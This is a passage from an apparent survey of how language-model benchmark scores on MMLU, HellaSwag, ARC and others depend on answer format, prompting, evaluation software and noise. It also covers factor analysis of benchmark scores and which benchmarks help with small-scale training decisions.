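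Practice at answering with letters best explains the newer models' results. If they had simply memorized more of HellaSwag, they should also have assigned higher probabilities to the right endings in the cloze format, where they had no significant lead. The argument is weaker for MMLU, because a model that had memorized the questions together with the letters of the right answers might score higher only in the lettered format.

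The comparison also does not show that the models were free of contamination. It detects only a difference between the groups, and HellaSwag had been public since 2019, so it could have appeared equally often in the training data of older and newer models.

Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent format practice. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, for its newer leaderboard partly because models were unlikely to have seen the items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models still led by about 1.5 points on each, and that the lead disappeared after the multiple-choice practice. Their term "training on the test task" covers both task practice and format practice, but the experiment had no practice sets for these two benchmarks, so the shared format is the likelier explanation.

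### Making an ability appear earlier

Researchers call an ability emergent if models stay near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. The older models began to improve on MMLU at about 10²² training operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After they practiced on 64,000 questions, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. With enough practice, accuracy also rose much more steadily with computing power. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

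Some researchers attribute emergence to the accuracy metric, because it counts each answer as right or wrong even if the model's probabilities improve gradually. They recommend the Brier score, which measures how far those probabilities are from the correct answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on lettered MMLU when they used this score. That makes sense if the model can't yet use letters, because the probabilities it assigns to them are then a poor measure of its knowledge.

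*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found a similar shift by finetuning partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, on each task. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, finetuning on the full dataset moved the rise in scores to before the earliest version tested. With less finetuning data, the rise was visible again, but in a stronger model. The point at which an ability appears therefore depends on how much task data the model is finetuned on.

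### Practising several formats

Practice at answering with letters could also help a model use its knowledge in other formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, using 11,842 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. Language models rewrote each question in four formats (lettered choices, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended), with three wordings of each. A tested model passed a format if it got at least two of the three wordings right.

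Researchers trained GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, on some of the questions and tested it on others. They trained one version only on lettered questions. They trained a second on the same number of examples, with 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only in the lettered format. They trained a third on every question in all four formats, which took about twice as many examples as either of the others.

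| Training | Lettered | True or false | Blank | Open | All four formats | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 | 76.7 |
| Letters only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 | 81.6 |
| Four formats for a random 30% | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 | 90.4 |
| Four formats for all questions | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 92.2 |

Training the model to answer with only a letter raised its multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not change its score on open questions. Its written answers showed no sign that it had learned more about the subjects, though the multiple-choice score alone might suggest it had.

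Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the share of questions passed in all four formats by the share passed in at least one. By this measure, letters-only practice made the model slightly less robust (14.8%, down from 15.8%), while full practice raised the figure to 21.3%. But a model that guesses will pass half of the true-or-false questions, so the share passed in at least one format includes many lucky guesses. A more informative measure is the share of questions passed with a blank that the model also passed in the other three formats. That share was 49% without training, 53% after letters-only practice and 60% after full practice. So letters-only practice probably didn't make the model less consistent, but full practice helped more.

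The gains may not come from the formats alone. The training and test questions come from the same six benchmarks, so the model could also have learned the subjects or the expected style of answer. On BIG-bench Hard, which wasn't part of the training, full practice raised scores by at most 1.2 points. Size also improves robustness. Without any practice, the 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 had a robustness of 28.9%, higher than the small version after full practice.

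### Is format practice a distortion or part of the ability?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think practice with the task format makes direct comparisons of base models nearly meaningless, though they don't regard it as cheating. They argue that MMLU scores reflect both knowledge and skill at lettered questions. Their main evidence is that the newer models' lead disappears in the cloze format. They propose giving every model the same practice, and compare this to the response to the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Organizers afterwards let everyone train that way instead of forbidding it.

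Gu and colleagues view the lettered format more favourably. They consider it the more realistic test for a model that can handle it, and cite the much higher scores that strong models get with letters. A different defence rests on the results for T0, whose training improved its performance on tasks it had never trained on, so the skill it learned is useful outside the test.

Both views can be right, because they concern different uses of a score. If people will use a model as it is, its ability to follow the format is part of what they get. But for claims that one model knows more than another, the evidence favours treating practice with lettered options as a distortion. That practice raised GLM4's score on lettered questions without improving its written answers, and few people outside exams ask questions that way.

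In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied a third use of benchmarks, choosing a model to train further. They fine-tuned 61 models separately on each of 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, BoolQ, RTE and WiC, much as researchers did for SuperGLUE in 2019. They then compared the model rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without the fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without fine-tuning and 88% with it.

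Fine-tuning can also teach a model the cues in a benchmark's answer options, so the rankings might agree partly because some models learn those cues better than others. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. For base models, they could predict the rankings after training fairly well from how accurately each model predicted ordinary new text before training (an average τ of 0.78).

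Giving every model the same training before a test can also hide real differences between them. If one developer has trained its model on more mathematics, that model may lose its lead once every other model has had the same training. The lead still matters to someone who wants to use the model without training it further.

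## Comparisons of published scores across models and reports

Most people who compare models get the scores from a leaderboard or from developers' reports. A difference between two published scores can come from the models or from how each team tested them.

### One science test in seven sources

Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores for several open models from six sources and added their own results under the OLMES standard.

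| Source | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Solved examples | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 47.9 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 25 | Cloze |
| Llama 2 paper | 42.4 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – | – | 0 | Cloze |
| Mistral 7B paper | – | 43.2 | 48.8 | 55.5 | – | 0 | Probably cloze |
| Falcon paper | 44.5 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 54.9 | – | 0 | Cloze |
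| OLMo paper | 47.5 | 48.5 | – | – | – | 0 | Cloze |
| Llama 3 model card | – | 53.7 | 67.6 | – | 78.6 | 25 | Lettered |
| OLMES | 49.7 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 5 | Better of the two |

On the leaderboard, Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. On Meta's model card for Llama 3, it leads by 11 points. Both results may be accurate for their format. These scores aren't enough to tell whether Llama 3 8B has more scientific knowledge or is better at answering with letters, as newer models often are.

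The number of solved examples in the prompt also seems to affect scores. The leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used the cloze format and divided each answer's log-probability by its number of characters, but the leaderboard included 25 solved examples in its prompts and the Llama 2 paper included none. The leaderboard's scores are 5 to 10 points higher for every model that appears in both.

Comparing two models' scores from different sources is especially risky. Llama 2 7B beats Falcon 7B in all five sources that list both, but comparing Llama 2's 43.2 from the Mistral paper with Falcon's 47.9 from the leaderboard would put Falcon almost 5 points ahead. Taking both scores from one source avoids that mistake, although the size of a lead still depends on the source. Mistral 7B leads Llama 2 7B by 6.9 points on the leaderboard and by 24.4 under OLMES.

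Gu and colleagues marked the Mistral paper's format as uncertain and its scoring rule as unknown, so readers cannot correct its scores for differences in method.

### Three programs for MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the evaluation software. Meta had adapted code written by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face tested eight models with both programs and with Stanford's HELM.

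The prompts were nearly the same. The harness left out a first line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM takes the text that the model would write and checks whether it is the right letter. If the most likely next token is "Zygote", the answer is wrong, even if the right letter is the most likely of the four.
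- The harness, in its version of January 2023, used the hybrid format and compared the options' full text, letters included.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
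| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B ranks first with the harness but third with the other two programs. The three weakest models score close to chance with the original code and 7 to 10 points higher with the harness, probably because they couldn't use the letters yet but the text of the options helped somewhat. The harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by almost 15 points and Falcon 40B's by only 3, and it isn't clear why the drops differ so much.

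Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, so the models must nearly always have ranked some answer letter above words like "Zygote". All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, which would have encouraged that.

EleutherAI's volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, which made later scores comparable with Meta's.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

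Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, ran 25 models through HELM and compared the results with the developers' published scores. The largest difference was 5 points, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

All eight models that were available only through a company's interface scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored higher, and the average difference was +0.5 points. These differences changed some rankings. For example, Claude 2.1 was ahead of Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B in the published scores (78.5 against 77.6) but behind it in HELM (73.5 against 77.8).

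The companies may have used prompts that suited their own models. But HELM may also have put chat models at a disadvantage by requiring them to answer with a single letter. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only the letter. So the pattern doesn't establish that the companies' scores were too high.

Mai and Liang also describe a clearly unfair comparison. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's published score of 86.4%. Gemini's score was obtained with an elaborate method in which the model reasons before it answers, while GPT-4's was obtained with an ordinary prompt containing five examples. With that kind of prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%.

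Such disagreements may be smaller for recent chat models. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares several programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that they use different instructions and temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and one program sets it to 1.0 while another sets it to 0.5. Even so, the scores that developers report match those from independent runs. Hua and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot's average accuracy changes little between templates if the grader can read its written answers.

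### Where SuperGLUE and HellaSwag stand now

By early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, half a point above the human estimate of 89.8. Six more correct answers on WSC, the smallest task, would produce a lead of that size.

On HellaSwag's official leaderboard, no entry between RoBERTa in July 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023 raised the best score by more than 0.4 points. The leaderboard is a poor measure of progress in those years because most researchers evaluated models on the validation set instead.

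Hugging Face dropped HellaSwag from its leaderboard in 2024, partly because scores were high and some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the benchmarks or on very similar data. It has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

Reports on the strongest models now mostly give scores on other benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found no HellaSwag, ARC or WinoGrande scores for the later models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks partly by how often they are used, counts 56 uses of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 36 of BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web.

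HellaSwag is still common in reports on base models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, includes these scores, all with three solved examples in the prompt:

| Base model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2 | 54.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.7 | 51.9 | 68.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77.2 | 52.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 76.2 | 54.2 | 68.3 |
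| EuroLLM 9B | 73.6 | 43.9 | 58.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 73.2 | 46.4 | 62.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 69.2 | 46.0 | 61.8 |

The EuroLLM team took the choice with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. They could have scored either the option letters or the text of the options, but the MMLU column suggests they scored the text. It lists 54.7% for Gemma 3 27B, which would be strangely low if the model had answered with letters. Llama 3 8B, a smaller and older model, scored 66.8% on MMLU when Mai and Liang had it answer with letters.

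These HellaSwag scores are also lower than the 85.2% that RoBERTa reached in 2019, but RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of HellaSwag items, whereas Gemma 3 was given three examples. The lower scores therefore don't show that Gemma 3 has less common sense than RoBERTa had. Plotting both numbers on one line would suggest a decline that probably didn't happen.

Other reports from 2026 use different procedures. *TuringLLM* (2026) tests HellaSwag with no solved examples on all 10,042 validation items. The model writes the option it selects, and a program extracts the answer. For ARC-Challenge, the report uses the 295 items of the development set, while OLMES uses the 1,172 test items. With 295 items, even a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

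*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, avoids most of these problems by evaluating all the models in a comparison with the same program and identical prompts. But its 16 base models all score between 40.4% and 46.8% on OpenBookQA, and because the test is small, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Most of the ranking could therefore be due to chance.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

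Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many test results. In its simplest form, model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, after rescaling all benchmarks to the same mean and spread, is

*z*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is model *i*'s level on the common factor, λⱼ is benchmark *j*'s loading on that factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. The factor explains a share λⱼ² of the variance in scores on benchmark *j*. If the unexplained parts are uncorrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

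In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,055 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard with results on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. One factor explained 79.3% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities on the six benchmarks. GSM8K had the lowest loading (0.771) and WinoGrande the highest (0.966), so the factor explains about 59% of the variance for GSM8K and 93% for WinoGrande.

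The benchmarks overlap so much that a model's results on some of them help predict its results on the others. Kipnis and colleagues estimated a model's full HellaSwag score from 93 selected HellaSwag items with a typical error of 1.5 points. Adding the model's results on selected items from the other five benchmarks reduced the error to 1.0. They estimated the average over all six benchmarks from only 858 of the 28,632 items, with an error of about 0.6 points.

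Other studies have found similar factors with different models and tests:

- Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. In people, such factors usually explain 40% to 50%.
- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a related method, on 77 base models and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80%.
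- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% for 156 models on ten current benchmarks.

The last study interprets this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, an average over HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande gives much less evidence than an average over three independent tests would.

The numbers of models are somewhat misleading because many entries on Hugging Face's leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing several batches of clones. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked too similar, partly by comparing their names. Their results hardly changed when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, though models with different names can still be closely related.

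### What could produce a common factor

A common factor isn't necessarily a common ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. If researchers ignored age, they would find a strong factor behind the two, even though a larger vocabulary doesn't make children taller.

For language models, size and training compute could play the role of age. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Kearns found a dominant factor in results from Hugging Face's leaderboard that appeared to be a proxy for model size. When he added size to the statistical model, that factor disappeared, and the new model better predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it.

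The number of parameters alone isn't enough to explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the two correlate at 0.54. If two tests were related only through a quantity that correlated with each at 0.54, they would correlate with each other at about 0.54² = 0.29, but the average correlation between the tests was 0.73. Training compute might explain more because it also depends on the amount of text, but Ilić and Gignac didn't have that information for enough models.

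Newer models tend to be better at most things, so Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. On 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date doesn't fully explain why the scores rise together. HellaSwag wasn't one of the five benchmarks, and 19 models is a small sample. The scores also came from reports that used different procedures. A developer who chose favourable settings for every benchmark would raise all of a model's scores together, which would look like general ability in this analysis.

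A shared answer format could also raise the correlation between benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as a test of reasoning, along with GSM8K and a set of elementary mathematics questions. But it correlated at only 0.58 and 0.45 with those two, and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they classed as reading. Hugging Face's leaderboard scored both HellaSwag and WinoGrande by the probability a model assigned to a text. Three groups of MMLU subjects, all with lettered options, correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, even though one covered law and ethics and another covered health. The shared formats may have raised these correlations, but similar content may have too, since HellaSwag and WinoGrande both describe everyday situations.

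Some evidence suggests that unequal training for benchmarks hides a common factor in the scores more than it creates one. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same training for each benchmark, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed more closely. If the agreement had come mainly from training on the format, equalizing that training should have weakened it.

More leaderboard scores wouldn't show why models' results differ, because the possible causes change together. A newer model has usually been trained with more compute, on different data and with more practice on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, for example by testing the same model in two formats or by training models of the same size on different data.

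### Which benchmarks help with small training decisions

Researchers who still use HellaSwag often use it to choose between ways of training a model. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a paper on selecting training text, uses it along with ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande. Since large models are expensive, developers usually try each option on small models and assume the one that does best will also be best at a larger scale.

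Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested that assumption for 30 benchmarks. Their main data came from models trained on 25 different collections of text, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / their mean

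A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. If 25 models score between 30% and 36%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6 / 0.5 = 12.

They also measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of text collections that rank in the same order with small and large models. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half right. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of using 150-million-parameter models to predict how the collections rank at 1 billion parameters.

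| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 64.6 | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 35.9 | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 44.8 | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 14.9 | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 8.8 | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 55.0% | 48.0 | 80.0% |
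| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |

Scoring HellaSwag by ordinary accuracy puts about a quarter of the pairs of models in the wrong order because the models' scores are too close together, even though they are steady from one checkpoint to the next. Scores on ARC-Challenge differ more between models but are less steady, and a 1-billion-parameter model's score moved within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. GSM8K is useless for comparing models this small because they can solve hardly any of its problems.

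Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy, but their ratio predicted it fairly well (a correlation of 0.79). HellaSwag is an exception because it has a higher ratio than MMLU but a lower decision accuracy.

A subset of a benchmark can be more useful than the whole. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. They suspected that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. With 57 subjects in MMLU, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7, so this is weak evidence.

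Replacing accuracy with bits per byte helped much more. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the right answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the earlier toaster example, the right ending had 29 characters and a natural log-probability of −14.5, which is 20.9 bits, or 0.72 bits per byte. A small improvement in the model always changes this number, while accuracy changes only when the right answer starts to score higher than a wrong one.

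Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy so that the same measure ranks both the small and the large models. The 95.3% for HellaSwag therefore shows that the order by bits per byte is stable across sizes, not that bits per byte predicts which large model will choose the right ending more often. Bits per byte also ignores the three wrong endings. This removes any advantage from spotting GPT's mistakes, but the test then measures how well a model predicts video captions and WikiHow articles. That may help a developer choose training data, even if it reveals little about common sense.
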